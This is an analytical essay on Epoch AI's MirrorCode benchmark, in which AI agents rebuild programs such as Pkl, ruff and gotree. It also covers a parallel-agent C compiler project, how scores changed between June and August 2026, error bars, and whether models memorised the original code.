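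Gotree does have an architecture. The agent has to make some decisions that affect almost the whole program, without seeing how Lemoine and Gascuel made them. But there aren't many such decisions, and trees are among the most familiar structures in programming. Once the shared code is right, the fortieth command is hardly more difficult to implement than the tenth. Later features can be harder to add to a programming language like Pkl, because a new feature can change how the existing ones behave.

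Once one engineer had written the shared code, several others could divide up the commands and finish much sooner than the estimated 2 to 17 weeks, because most of the time would go into short, independent jobs. An AI that can complete hundreds of hours of such work in one run may still fail on a shorter project in which each decision depends on many earlier ones.

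## The largest programs: Pkl, ruff and a C compiler

According to the paper, as quoted by Clark, 17 of MirrorCode's 25 targets had at least one perfect run by June. Four more, including gotree, had a run above 99%, and the remaining four never reached 99%.

A target counts among the 17 solved if any model, in any language, had one perfect run on it. If agents succeed on a target 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. So some of the 17 may be programs that agents usually fail to rebuild. This helps explain why the best model's average solve rate was only 56%, although 17 of the 25 targets (68%) were solved.

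### Pkl, a language for settings

Apple released Pkl in 2024. Programmers use it to write the settings of other software, which often repeat the same information with small changes, for example once for a test copy of a website and once for the public one. In Pkl, they can write the shared part once:

```
staging {
  host = "staging.example.com"
  url = "https://\(host)/login"
}

live = (staging) {
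  host = "www.example.com"
}
```

The last three lines define `live` as a copy of `staging` with a different host. The command `pkl eval` prints both groups of settings in full. In the `live` group, `url` is `https://www.example.com/login`. Pkl computes that address from the new host; it isn't written in the file.

An interpreter that calculated `url` as soon as it reached that line would get the staging address and copy it to `live`. To avoid this, the interpreter has to store the formula and calculate it only when something needs the value. No small fix would achieve that, because the change affects variables, functions, loops and almost everything else in the language that can contain a formula.

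Pkl can also check settings. For example, `port: Int(isBetween(1, 65535))` requires a whole number in that range. The parts of the interpreter that check types and do calculations therefore depend on each other, because checking a rule like this requires a calculation, and every new value may have a rule attached.

If someone sets the port to a value the file doesn't allow, such as 70000, Pkl prints an error message that quotes the broken rule and shows where it is in the file. If the tests include error messages, an agent's version must do the same, so it has to record the position of each piece of the file it reads. An agent that didn't plan for this at the start would have to change the code that reads the file and then everything that uses its results.

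In Pkl, unlike in gotree, even a short settings file may use half a dozen features together, and each new feature the agent adds can break those it has already written. So the objection that MirrorCode's targets are mostly collections of separate functions is weak for Pkl.

On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski guessed that models would complete several programs, including Pkl, if they had more tokens. The paper later reported, in a passage quoted by Clark, that Claude Opus 4.7 had "reimplemented pkl". This fits Adamczewski's guess but doesn't show that extra tokens made the difference, because Opus 4.7 was also newer than the models in the preliminary results.

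### Whether any model solved a Large target

According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's chart of results shows that no model solved any of the Large targets. This contradicts the report about Pkl only if Pkl is a Large target and Opus 4.7 passed all of Pkl's tests. Neither Clark's quotations nor Epoch AI's main page settles either point.

Pkl is probably in the Large bucket, since it has nearly four times as many lines as gotree and Adamczewski chose it as his example of the hardest group. But the Pkl run may not have passed every test, and a near-perfect program would count as a failure on a chart of solve rates. In the passage Clark quotes, the paper describes gotree as "successfully reimplemented", even though the best versions failed one test in 2,001. The next sentence gives Pkl as a still larger example of the same thing, so the looser meaning may apply to it as well.

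Alternatively, Pkl may be a Medium target and Opus 4.7 may have passed everything, which would also make both accounts correct. A near-perfect run on a Large target seems somewhat more likely, but the evidence is weak.

The Decoder's report implies that agents had got well beyond small utilities by June, even if they hadn't finished any Large programs. The leaderboard has 15 Medium and Large targets, which leaves ten Small ones. If no Large target had a perfect run, at least seven of the 17 perfectly rebuilt targets must be Medium.

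### Ruff, giac_subset and mailauth

According to the paper, the models struggled most with ruff and also had particular trouble with giac_subset and mailauth. These are probably three of the four targets on which no run reached 99%. The passages Clark quotes don't explain why these programs were difficult, so the explanations here are inferred from what the programs do.

Ruff is a linter and formatter for the programming language Python. The linter looks for likely mistakes, and the formatter makes the layout consistent. For example, if a file begins with `import os`, which loads functions for dealing with the operating system, but never uses them, Ruff reports the unused import with a rule code, F401, and its position, line 1, column 8.

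The agent's version has to understand a good deal of Python to tell whether a file uses `os` after importing it, because programmers sometimes put type information in quotation marks. The quoted text in `def read(path: "os.PathLike")` uses the import, but in `print("os")` it is just text. An agent could start by searching the rest of the file for `os`, but that search would match both.

Ruff has hundreds of rules, and several can apply to the same line. Suppose one test file produces 30 messages, and the agent's version has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right. It would match the whole output only about 74% of the time. It would also fail the test if it printed an extra message or put the right messages in the wrong order.

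Ruff's formatter normally leaves a short call like `total(a, b)` on one line, but if the programmer has written a comma after the `b`, it puts each item on a separate line. The agent can discover this by running ruff, and it can test any other layout it thinks of in the same way. The job is probably hard because of the number of layouts to think of and the ways they combine.

Giac is a computer algebra system, which works with formulas as well as numbers, and giac_subset presumably covers part of it. A rebuilt version can fail even when its answer is mathematically correct. If the original factors x² − 1 as `(x-1)*(x+1)`, for example, a rebuild that prints `(x+1)*(x-1)` doesn't match it.

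In calculus, a correct answer can take even more forms. An integral of sin x cos x is ½ sin² x, but −½ cos² x and −¼ cos 2x are equally correct, because the three differ only by constants. The agent would have to work out which method Giac uses and how it simplifies the result. If the tests cover integrals, a model could solve every one correctly and still fail many of the tests.

Mailauth checks whether an email really comes from the organisation it appears to come from. One common method is DKIM, in which the sender's server adds a digital signature. The receiving program calculates a hash, a short code that depends on every character of the message, and compares it with the one in the signature. Depending on which set of rules applies, the program must either leave spaces alone or, before calculating the hash, reduce several spaces to one and remove spaces at the ends of lines.

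If an agent's version handles one space wrongly, it computes a completely different hash and rejects a genuine email. The agent can't use the wrong hash to find the mistake. It may also have to write the cryptography itself if its language's standard tools lack the necessary functions.

Bad tests could be another cause. Epoch AI says its tasks contain enough information to be fair, and a perfect run on a target proves that an agent can find out everything that target's tests require. Eight targets have no perfect run and so lack this proof. The existence of the original program proves that it can be written, but not that an outsider could discover every tested detail by running it. A single test for a feature that the documentation and examples never mention could stop every model at 99.9%. It would take many such tests to explain why the best attempts at some targets stayed below 99%.

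### How line counts mislead

By line count, qsv_select is 43% bigger than Pkl. A typical use of the command is:

```
qsv select name,email customers.csv
```

This prints only the name and email columns of a customer list. The user can also select columns by number or range, reverse their order, or exclude some of them. The agent has to handle awkward cases, such as two columns with the same name or a name that contains a comma. This takes some care, but it is nothing like building a language.

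The 87,000-line count probably covers the whole qsv toolkit. If so, it would be misleading to say after a perfect run on this target that AI had rebuilt an 87,000-line program.

Line counts can also understate the work. Adamczewski's figure of roughly a hundred thousand lines for the biggest targets leaves out third-party packages, whose functionality a MirrorCode agent has to write itself. A 5,000-line program that relies on a large package for its hardest parts could take longer to rebuild than a self-contained program of 20,000 lines.

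Epoch AI could get a better measure of size by running all the tests on each original program and counting the lines executed, including those in packages. Tools for this already exist. The count would still be imperfect, since an agent may find a shorter way to do the same job, but it would reduce qsv_select's measured size to roughly what it should be.

### Nineteen days on one task

The 19-day, $2,600 run was on "one of the largest" tasks, but neither the main page nor Epoch AI's newsletter identifies the program or model or gives the score. If the task was in the Large bucket and The Decoder is right about that bucket, the run failed at least one test.

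The 19-day run lasted about 33 times as long as Opus 4.7's 14-hour run on gotree but cost only about ten times as much, or $5.70 an hour compared with $18. The hourly cost may be lower because the agent spent much of the time waiting for tests to finish or for the model's servers to respond, or because it used a cheaper model.

It does show that an agent can keep working on one task for weeks without human intervention. The scaffold's reminders and compaction help only by keeping the session open. The model still has to choose useful next steps, and it is unknown whether it was still doing so in the third week.

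At the run's average rate of spending, a $10 limit would have ended it in less than two hours. The seven-day limit on the August leaderboard would have stopped it 37% of the way through. Whether stopping then would have changed the result depends on when the agent stopped making progress, which a graph of the share of tests passed on each day would show. If the share was still rising on day 19, even $2,600 was too small a budget, but if it had been flat since day five, the agent wasted most of the money.

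### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic has tried a larger project, giving the agents a different kind of help. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, with the goal of compiling the Linux kernel. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000.

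Each agent worked in its own container on a copy of the code. Whenever a session ended, a simple script started another. No agent was in charge. To claim a task, such as working on `if` statements, an agent put a small file named after the task in a shared folder. If another agent had already claimed it, the version control system made the second agent choose a different task. Carlini also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

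The agents started every session with no memory of the previous ones, so Carlini told them to keep detailed notes on their progress. In a MirrorCode run, one agent instead continues a single session with the help of summaries, but neither method lets the model see the whole project at once.

The agents had no internet access, but they had GCC, a standard C compiler developed over decades. GCC became essential when they reached the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could pick a different failing test. The kernel was a single test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work.

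Carlini solved this by building most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If not, the agent recompiled some of them with GCC and tried again. If one file out of 100 caused the failure, an agent could find it in about seven attempts by halving the group each time. This method let different agents look for different bugs. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler built two particular files, and these took extra work to find.

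A MirrorCode agent can compare its program with the original as often as it likes, but it can't replace half of its Pkl interpreter with half of Apple's to see whether a bug goes away. It sees only that the final output is wrong and has to find the cause in its own code.

On the other hand, the compiler didn't have to match GCC's output. Two compilers can turn the same C program into different instructions, and both are right if the resulting program works correctly. MirrorCode would be far harder if it required a compiler's output to match the original's exactly, as it does for a calendar program. Carlini's compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites he tried, which was impressive for his purposes but would count as a failure on MirrorCode.

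### The human part and the remaining faults

Carlini didn't supervise each step, but he says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found good test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known open-source programs, and added new tests when he noticed the agents making mistakes. He kept the printed results short so they wouldn't fill up the model's context. He also added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests, because Claude would otherwise spend hours running them all.

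Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks to stop agents from making such changes. He had also decided some of the design in advance, including how the compiler should represent a program while optimizing it. No one does any of this during a MirrorCode run. The $20,000 covered the model but not Carlini's time, so it understates the project's cost.

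The finished compiler could build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiled the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. But it couldn't replace GCC. It failed on some projects, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off.

The new compiler also still needed GCC to build part of Linux. On the x86 processors in most PCs, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage must fit into 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC was used for this stage instead. The new assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished binary, also still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.

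In *The Claude C Compiler*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who worked on the C compiler Clang. Lattner was generally impressed and thought the code looked like "a competent textbook implementation". That seems fair. C is an old language with a published standard, and generations of students have learned to write compilers for it. The agents had the difficult task of making a very large number of known techniques work together, but they didn't have to invent a new kind of compiler.

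In January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported that its agents had written more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. The browser was ten times as long as Anthropic's compiler, but it still fell far short of an ordinary browser. The compiler can build Linux, which is much better evidence that a program works than its length is.

Carlini tried hard to fix the compiler's remaining faults but only partly succeeded. He thought the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. Adamczewski had the impression that Carlini stopped largely on a gut feeling that progress was stalling, but acknowledged that he didn't know Carlini's criteria and that $20,000 might have been the spending limit.

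The project used about 2.1 billion tokens. A single attempt on MirrorCode's August leaderboard may use 10 billion, nearly five times as many, if both count tokens in the same way. Carlini's experience suggests that more tokens may not always produce a better program. If each new feature breaks an old one, the agent can keep working indefinitely without getting closer to finishing.

A better model can change that. Carlini had given the same project to earlier versions of Claude. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real program, and its successor, Opus 4.6, wrote one that could compile Linux.

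## The scores of June and August 2026, and why they differ

When Epoch AI released MirrorCode in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder. By early August, GPT-5.5's solve rate had fallen to about 10% because Epoch AI had changed the settings. One of the changes, leaving out the easiest programs, is enough to explain nearly all of the drop.

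### What the June scores consisted of

The solve rate is an average over the 25 target programs, so Opus 4.7's 56% is equivalent to solving 14 of them every time. In practice, a model solves some programs in only a fraction of its runs.

Ten of the 25 programs are in the Small bucket. The table shows what would be left for the 15 Medium and Large programs if a model solved these ten in every run.

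| Model | June solve rate | Equivalent in programs | Left after the 10 Small ones | Implied solve rate on the other 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 14 | 4 | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 11 | 1 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 32% | 8 | none | (assumption fails) |

Gemini's score is equivalent to solving only eight programs, so it failed about a fifth of its runs on the Small ones, or more if it solved any harder programs. The other two models may also have failed some Small runs, in which case they did better on the harder programs than the table implies. For example, if Opus 4.7 solved 90% of its Small runs, its rate on the other 15 programs was 33%.

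The reader who criticised the targets in a comment on Epoch AI's June newsletter also called the 56% "heavily skewed towards the simplest tasks". This is right if the table's assumption holds, because the Small programs then account for 71% of Opus 4.7's score and 91% of GPT-5.5's.

The leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30%, The Decoder reports, and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Thirty per cent is seven or eight programs, so those models may have solved almost none of the 15 harder ones. The rise from 30% to 56% would then combine two changes: models became reliable on small utilities, and they went from solving almost none of the larger programs to solving about a quarter. The second change is much more interesting for a benchmark about large projects, but the average doesn't separate the two.

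Since failed runs usually pass at least 90% of the tests, GPT-5.5 probably wrote many programs that went wrong on only a few commands.

### What each generation costs

The cost of a run tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 but fell by two thirds between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7. The cost depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used, and either can change with a new model. A new model may cost more because it keeps working on a program that its predecessor gave up on.

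The cost per solved program is more informative than the cost per run. Suppose both older models had a solve rate of 30%, and an average run cost $100 with GPT-5 and $300 with Opus 4.1. Each solve would then cost $333 with GPT-5 and $1,000 with Opus 4.1. With the newer models' June solve rates, the cost per solve would rise to $682 for GPT-5.5 and fall to $179 for Opus 4.7.

On these assumptions, OpenAI's cost per solve doubled and Anthropic's fell by more than 80%. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5.5, because its additional solves were presumably on harder programs. If GPT-5 couldn't complete those programs at any price, there is no earlier cost to compare with.

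The increase at OpenAI is consistent with the general fall in AI prices, because a new top model can cost more than the last one while a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's October summary of their work, David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter over the past three years, or roughly 13-fold per year. At that rate, matching Opus 4.7's $251 run on gotree would cost $133 a quarter later and about $20 after a year. The rate may not apply to gotree, because it describes AI in general and a 14-hour programming session is unusual. Epoch AI could find out by recording, each quarter, the cheapest model that rebuilds gotree equally well.

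### The new settings

The leaderboard differs from the June paper in four main ways, which Epoch AI lists in a note on the main MirrorCode page.

| | June paper | August leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | all 25 | the 15 Medium and Large ones |
| Programming languages | six for Small and Medium programs | two, generally Go and Ada |
| Tokens per run | 1 billion, except on Large programs | 10 billion |
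| Time per run | no limit | 7 days |

Three attempts per program and language make 90 runs for each model. With six languages, there would be 270. The 90 runs would cost about $22,600 if each cost as much as Opus 4.7's run on gotree, or $234,000 if each cost $2,600, like the 19-day run. Using fewer languages is a sensible way to save money, since testing a model on six versions of one program reveals less about it than testing it on six different programs.

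Every program has the same weight in the score. Solving a program in all six of its runs adds 6.7 percentage points, and each successful run adds 1.1. GPT-5.5's 10% therefore equals nine successful runs. It could have solved one program every time and another half the time, which would suggest a sharp limit to what it can do. It could also have solved nine programs once each, which would suggest that it is unreliable across a wide range of programs.

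Ten billion tokens may be more than some models can use in a week. An agent normally rereads its context at every step. If the budget counts that text every time, an agent with 200,000 tokens in its context would use up the 10 billion in 50,000 steps. To do that in seven days, it would have to finish a step every 12 seconds, including the time for compiling and testing. Epoch AI also runs the models at high reasoning effort where it can, which slows them further because they generate more text before acting.

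A slow model will probably reach the time limit before the token limit, in which case its score would depend partly on the speed of its developer's servers. That is reasonable for measuring what a customer could get done in a week, but less so for measuring what the model is capable of.

A typical run also doesn't use the whole token budget. Carlini's C compiler cost roughly $9.50 per million tokens. At that price, using all 10 billion tokens would cost about $95,000 per run, and Epoch AI is unlikely to be paying that 90 times for each model.

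### Why GPT-5.5 fell from 44% to about 10%

The early August scores are known only second-hand. Claude Fable 5, a newer model from Anthropic, scored about 64%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 21%, and GPT-5.5 about 10%.

If GPT-5.5 solved all ten Small programs and 11% of the rest, its average over 25 programs would be:

(10 × 100% + 15 × 11%) ÷ 25 ≈ 47%

This is close to its actual June score of 44%. A rate of 95% on the Small programs and 10% on the others gives an average of exactly 44%. The same ability can therefore produce either score, depending on whether the Small programs count.

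The calculation leaves out the other changes, which could have raised or lowered the score. Ada is one of the six languages in the June paper but accounts for about half of the leaderboard's runs, which probably lowered the score. Epoch AI calls Ada a "low-resource" language, meaning there is relatively little Ada code to learn from. If a model solved 12% of its runs in each of the other five languages and 6% in Ada, its average would be 11% over all six languages but 9% over Go and Ada.

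The larger token budget should have raised the score, at least on the Medium programs, where it went from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens. It helps only in runs that would otherwise have stopped at the old limit, but models were still making progress at their limits in April, so one might have expected a clear gain.

There is little sign of a gain for GPT-5.5. Its June score implies a score of between 7% and 13% on the 15 harder programs, with 7% if it solved every Small run and 13% if it solved 90% of them. The August score is in the middle of that range. The additional tokens may not have helped, or they may have helped but Ada and the seven-day limit cancelled out the gain. The effect of the new budget is even less clear on the Large programs, because the 1-billion-token limit didn't apply to them in June.

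Epoch AI could remove part of this uncertainty without paying for new runs. It could average only the June results for Go and Ada on the Medium programs, then compare them with the August results on the same programs. The main remaining differences would be the budget and the time limit. To separate their effects, Epoch AI would have to run a model again with one of them changed.

### How far Claude Fable 5 went beyond the June models

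The improvement on large programs is likely to be much bigger than the eight points between the best scores of June and August, 56% and 64%. Opus 4.7's 56% includes the Small programs, while Fable 5's 64% covers only the 15 harder ones, on which Opus 4.7 probably solved between a quarter and a third of its runs. Some of the improvement may come from the larger budget. Epoch AI still gave 56% as the best score on 8 July, about a month before the 64% appeared.

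Fable 5 must also have solved programs that no model had fully solved in June. Its rate of 64% over 15 programs equals 9.6 programs, so it solved at least ten of them at least once. In June, 17 of the 25 targets had a perfect run. If those 17 included all ten Small programs, only seven of the other 15 had one. Fable 5 would then have solved at least three programs that had not been fully solved in June, unless Epoch AI had changed the tests in the meantime.

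These projects were not necessarily much bigger than ones models had managed before. A model would gain 27 percentage points on the leaderboard if it corrected the last few mistakes on gotree and the three other near-perfect targets from June in every run. Fixing a fault with date annotations in gotree is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can build larger software.

The 100% rule makes differences between models look large for the same reason. Suppose a program gives a model many independent chances to make a mistake, and the model avoids all of them in 21% of its runs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. A model that made half as many mistakes would succeed 46% of the time. To reach 64%, it would have to make about 71% fewer. That is a big improvement in accuracy, but users who can tolerate a few faults would notice it much less than the threefold difference in solve rate suggests.

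### What the error bars mean

Epoch AI shows each leaderboard score with an error bar of one standard error in each direction. A standard error estimates how much a result would typically vary if someone repeated the measurement. For MirrorCode, that could mean running the model again on the same 15 programs, or choosing 15 other programs of the same kind, which involves much more luck.

For a score of 64% over 90 runs, six on each of 15 programs, chance differences between runs on the same programs give a standard error of at most √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 90), or about 5 percentage points. The choice of programs can cause a larger error. If a model solves each program either always or never, six runs on a program give no more information than one, so there are only 15 results and the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 15), or about 12 points.

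The table gives both figures for the three August scores.

| Model | Score | Luck in the runs, at most | Choice of programs, if each is solved always or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64% | ±5 | ±12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21% | ±4 | ±11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | ±3 | ±8 |

The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For Fable 5 and Sol, using the larger figures, that is about 16 points. The actual difference of 43 points is 2.6 times as large, and chance alone would rarely produce it. Fable 5 is very probably better than Sol at this kind of task, including on programs that aren't in the benchmark.

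Sol's 11-point lead over GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret. Sol probably does better on these 15 programs, since the lead is about twice the standard error for that narrower comparison. With the larger errors, the lead is less than one standard error, and a different selection of programs might have put GPT-5.5 ahead.

Two models may be equally good even if their bars don't overlap, because each bar extends only one standard error either side of the score. If two bars of equal length just touch, the scores are 1.4 standard errors of the difference apart. Two equally good models would score at least that far apart about 16% of the time.

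Comparing the models program by program is more precise, because all of them attempt the same 15. Suppose one model always solves nine programs and another always solves six, a difference of 20 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is 18 points. But if the nine include all six that the weaker model solved, the models differ on only three programs, all in the stronger model's favor, and the standard error falls to about 10 points. The error bars on individual scores can therefore make the evidence for a difference look weaker than it is. However the error is calculated, 15 programs is a small sample, and because one team chose them, they may not be typical of software in general.

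### Newer models and the software engineering index

OpenAI and Anthropic have released several models since August. GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored below Claude Fable 5 on the MirrorCode leaderboard, although it was newer and did very well on other tests. Results on another Epoch AI measure are similar.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra a general score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. On a version that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. Astra's strength is mathematics, where it scores 170.

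Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better on software benchmarks than their general scores would predict. That makes it less likely that the Claude models lead on MirrorCode merely because of Epoch AI's choice of programs.

A three-point difference on the index is small. Epoch AI estimates that the best general scores have risen by 14 points per year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so three points correspond to about 11 weeks of progress. The difference is also within the usual uncertainty, since the 90% interval for OpenAI's older model o3 ran from 145.3 to 148.5, more than three points wide. The software index uses fewer benchmarks than the general one and can score a model on only two, so it is probably less precise.

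This raises a question about MirrorCode. Fable 5.1 is only two points above Sol on the general index, and Fable 5, its predecessor, was probably no further ahead. Yet on MirrorCode Fable 5 scored three times as high as Sol. Part of the explanation is Claude's advantage in software, and some of it may be luck, but the way benchmarks convert ability into scores matters too. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the formula behind the index:

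predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is steep, a slightly better model scores far higher.

Scores of 64% and 21% correspond to α(C − D) values of about 0.6 and −1.3. On a benchmark with a third of the slope and a difficulty halfway between the two models, the same models would score about 58% and 42%. MirrorCode may well have a steep slope, because a slightly more careful model can turn many near-perfect programs into perfect ones. Two models can therefore be close on the index and far apart on MirrorCode without either result being wrong.

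The software index can't replace MirrorCode for tracking progress over several years. Epoch AI scales it to rise at the same pace as the general index, so if models improved twice as fast at software as at everything else, the long-term trend wouldn't show it. Index values can also change after publication because Epoch AI recalculates them together as new results come in. A solve rate on the same 15 programs, with the same budget and time limit, would be easier to compare from year to year until the best models approach 100%.

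By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the general index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

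## Whether models remembered the original code

MirrorCode's targets are open-source programs, and AI developers train their models on huge amounts of public code. An agent can't look up gotree's source code during a run, but that code was probably in its model's training data. Epoch AI calls this data contamination and warns that it may have inflated the scores.

Whether models remembered the original code affects what one can conclude from the results. Clark thinks the more important lesson of MirrorCode is that an AI can explore an "alien software program" and build its own version just by using it, but a program isn't alien to a model that has already read its code. A company that wants an AI to replace an internal program would also want to know whether success on gotree depended on memory, because no model has seen the internal program's code.

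### Copying, recalling and knowing

In the crudest form of memorisation, the model copies whole functions from Lemoine and Gascuel's code, perhaps with a few names changed.

A model could also remember how gotree works without remembering the text. For example, it might recall that gotree stores support scores with branches, and so avoid the mistake that appears only when the user moves the root. In Go, a simplified version of that decision looks like this:

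```
type Edge struct {
    Length, Support float64
}
```

In Ada, it looks like this:

```
type Edge is record
   Length, Support : Float;
end record;
```

The two share little text beyond a few names, but they have the same design, and remembering a large program's design may be more useful than remembering its text.

Finally, a model may have learned the subject in training. Its training data cover evolutionary trees, the Newick format and other programs that handle them. A biologist who programs would use the same knowledge, and that wouldn't be considered cheating. The reader who complained under Epoch AI's newsletter that the training data hold "droves of examples" of the functions in MirrorCode was mostly describing this kind of knowledge. Such knowledge makes the achievement less original, but it would help just as much with an unpublished program for biologists.

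When many programs do the same job, it is hard to tell whether a model remembers the original's design or is using general knowledge. *Soft contamination*, a study of training data that match a test question in substance but not in wording, treats such data as a source of shallow generalisation, where a model does well only on tasks very similar to those it has seen. The CommonMark converter is a likely case, since programmers have written Markdown converters in dozens of languages. A model that had never seen the C original could have learned the usual design from these other converters.

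Even a partial memory of the original code is useful on MirrorCode, because the agent can check what it remembers by running the original program.

### Epoch AI's memorisation screen

Epoch AI screened its target programs for signs that models had memorised them. It reports that models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did.

Researchers often test for memorisation by asking a model to reproduce code it shouldn't be able to infer from the information given, then comparing the result with the original. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* did this for SWE-bench, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks from public projects. Up to 35% of the sequences of five consecutive words or symbols matched the real code on two versions of SWE-bench, compared with at most 18% on other coding benchmarks. Some overlap, like that on the other benchmarks, is normal because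 code is repetitive and programmers working independently write many of the same short sequences.

Epoch AI concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results but may have contributed to them. The two findings don't support a much stronger conclusion. Models rebuilt programs that passed the screen, so they didn't need to have memorised a program to rebuild it. They also failed on some programs that didn't pass, so memorising a program wasn't enough.

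Memorisation can still improve a model's chances without being necessary or sufficient. The table below uses the real totals from June, 25 programs and 17 with a perfect run, but the division into two groups is invented.

| | Signs of memorisation | No signs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 5 | 20 |
| Programs with a perfect run | 4 | 13 |
| Share | 80% | 65% |

Both of Epoch AI's findings would be true here. Models rebuilt 13 programs without any sign of memorisation and failed on one that they had partly memorised. The success rate would still be 15 percentage points higher for the memorised programs, but even if the four successes among them were due entirely to memory, they would make up less than a quarter of all successes.

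Comparing results on memorised and unmemorised programs could mislead, because the two groups may also differ in difficulty. Popular programs appear more often in training data, through copies, tutorials and discussions, and some of them are also very large. Models might fail on many memorised programs because they are difficult, even if memory helped. A fairer comparison would use programs of similar difficulty.

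Epoch AI's main page doesn't name the programs that models rebuilt without signs of memorisation. If they were mostly utilities like `cal`, the finding would be weak evidence about Pkl.

### What a comparison of text can miss

A screen that compares text would miss a model that remembered the logic of a function but wrote it differently. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the training data of four open-source models, gave each model a function's name, its inputs and some of the preceding code, and had it write the rest of the function.

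A coding agent then made up ten inputs for each function and ran both versions on them. Meeus and colleagues counted the two versions as equivalent if they behaved the same on at least 80% of the inputs.

A model may write an equivalent function simply because there is an obvious way to do it. To allow for this, the researchers gave the same task to a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model that hadn't trained on the code. They counted a function as memorised only if the exposed model got it right and the reference model didn't.

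In one example, the exposed model reproduced a function's fixed rules in completely reorganised code. Its version matched the original on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none. The exposed model's version scored 0.26 on a standard measure of overlapping text, far below the researchers' threshold of 0.75 for near-copying.

Overall, the models had memorised between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions in this way, and an ordinary check would have missed this because the text was too different. The researchers had chosen functions with distinctive logic, such as business rules, so the rates don't apply to code in general. If they did, a model would remember the logic of between 3 and 34 functions in a program with 1,000. That is far too few to rebuild the program from memory, but they could include an obscure function that would otherwise have kept the model from a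 perfect score.

The leading models probably remember more than that. In the same study, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had memorisation rates 20% to 70% higher than a version with 7 billion. Memorisation was also more common where the training data contained many similar functions, as it would for a popular program that people have copied and adapted.

Epoch AI can't easily copy the method, because it would need a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.7 that had never seen the target programs. Models trained before Pkl came out in 2024 can't have seen its public release, but they are much weaker at programming and would probably fail on Pkl whether or not remembering the code helps.

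In *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks modelled on Meta's ProgramBench, Vetto argues that there is less reason to worry about models having seen a program's code, because this doesn't mean they can recover the code from the program's behaviour. Vetto compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B often can't answer when given B and asked for A.

The comparison would fit better if the agent had to recognise an unnamed program from its output. Documentation normally names the program, so an agent that reads "gotree" at the top of a manual can try to recall gotree's code. But Vetto is right that having read something once doesn't mean being able to reproduce it. Models read most of their training data only a few times and can't recite most of it.

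### Ada as an experiment

The August leaderboard uses both Go and Ada, which provides another test because Ada is rare in public code. *StarCoder* (2023) lists Ada as 0.034% of an early open-source coding model's training data, compared with 3.1% for Go and 7.9% for Python. Newer models have different training data, but Ada is probably still rare in it.

That collection still had 30,934 Ada files, enough for a model to learn the language. But it is very unlikely that any model was trained on an Ada version of gotree or Pkl, so a model that relied on copying should do much worse in Ada.

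The scores by language, like the overall August scores, are known only second-hand.

| Model | Go | Ada | Drop in points | Share of the Go score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64% | 61% | 3 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 19% | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 5% | 12 | 71% |

The scores for the two languages are at least consistent with the overall scores. Averaging the two languages gives 62.5% for Fable 5, 21.5% for Sol and 11% for GPT-5.5, against overall scores of about 64%, 21% and 10%. The small differences could come from rounding and from the two exceptions that Epoch AI makes to the usual pair of languages.

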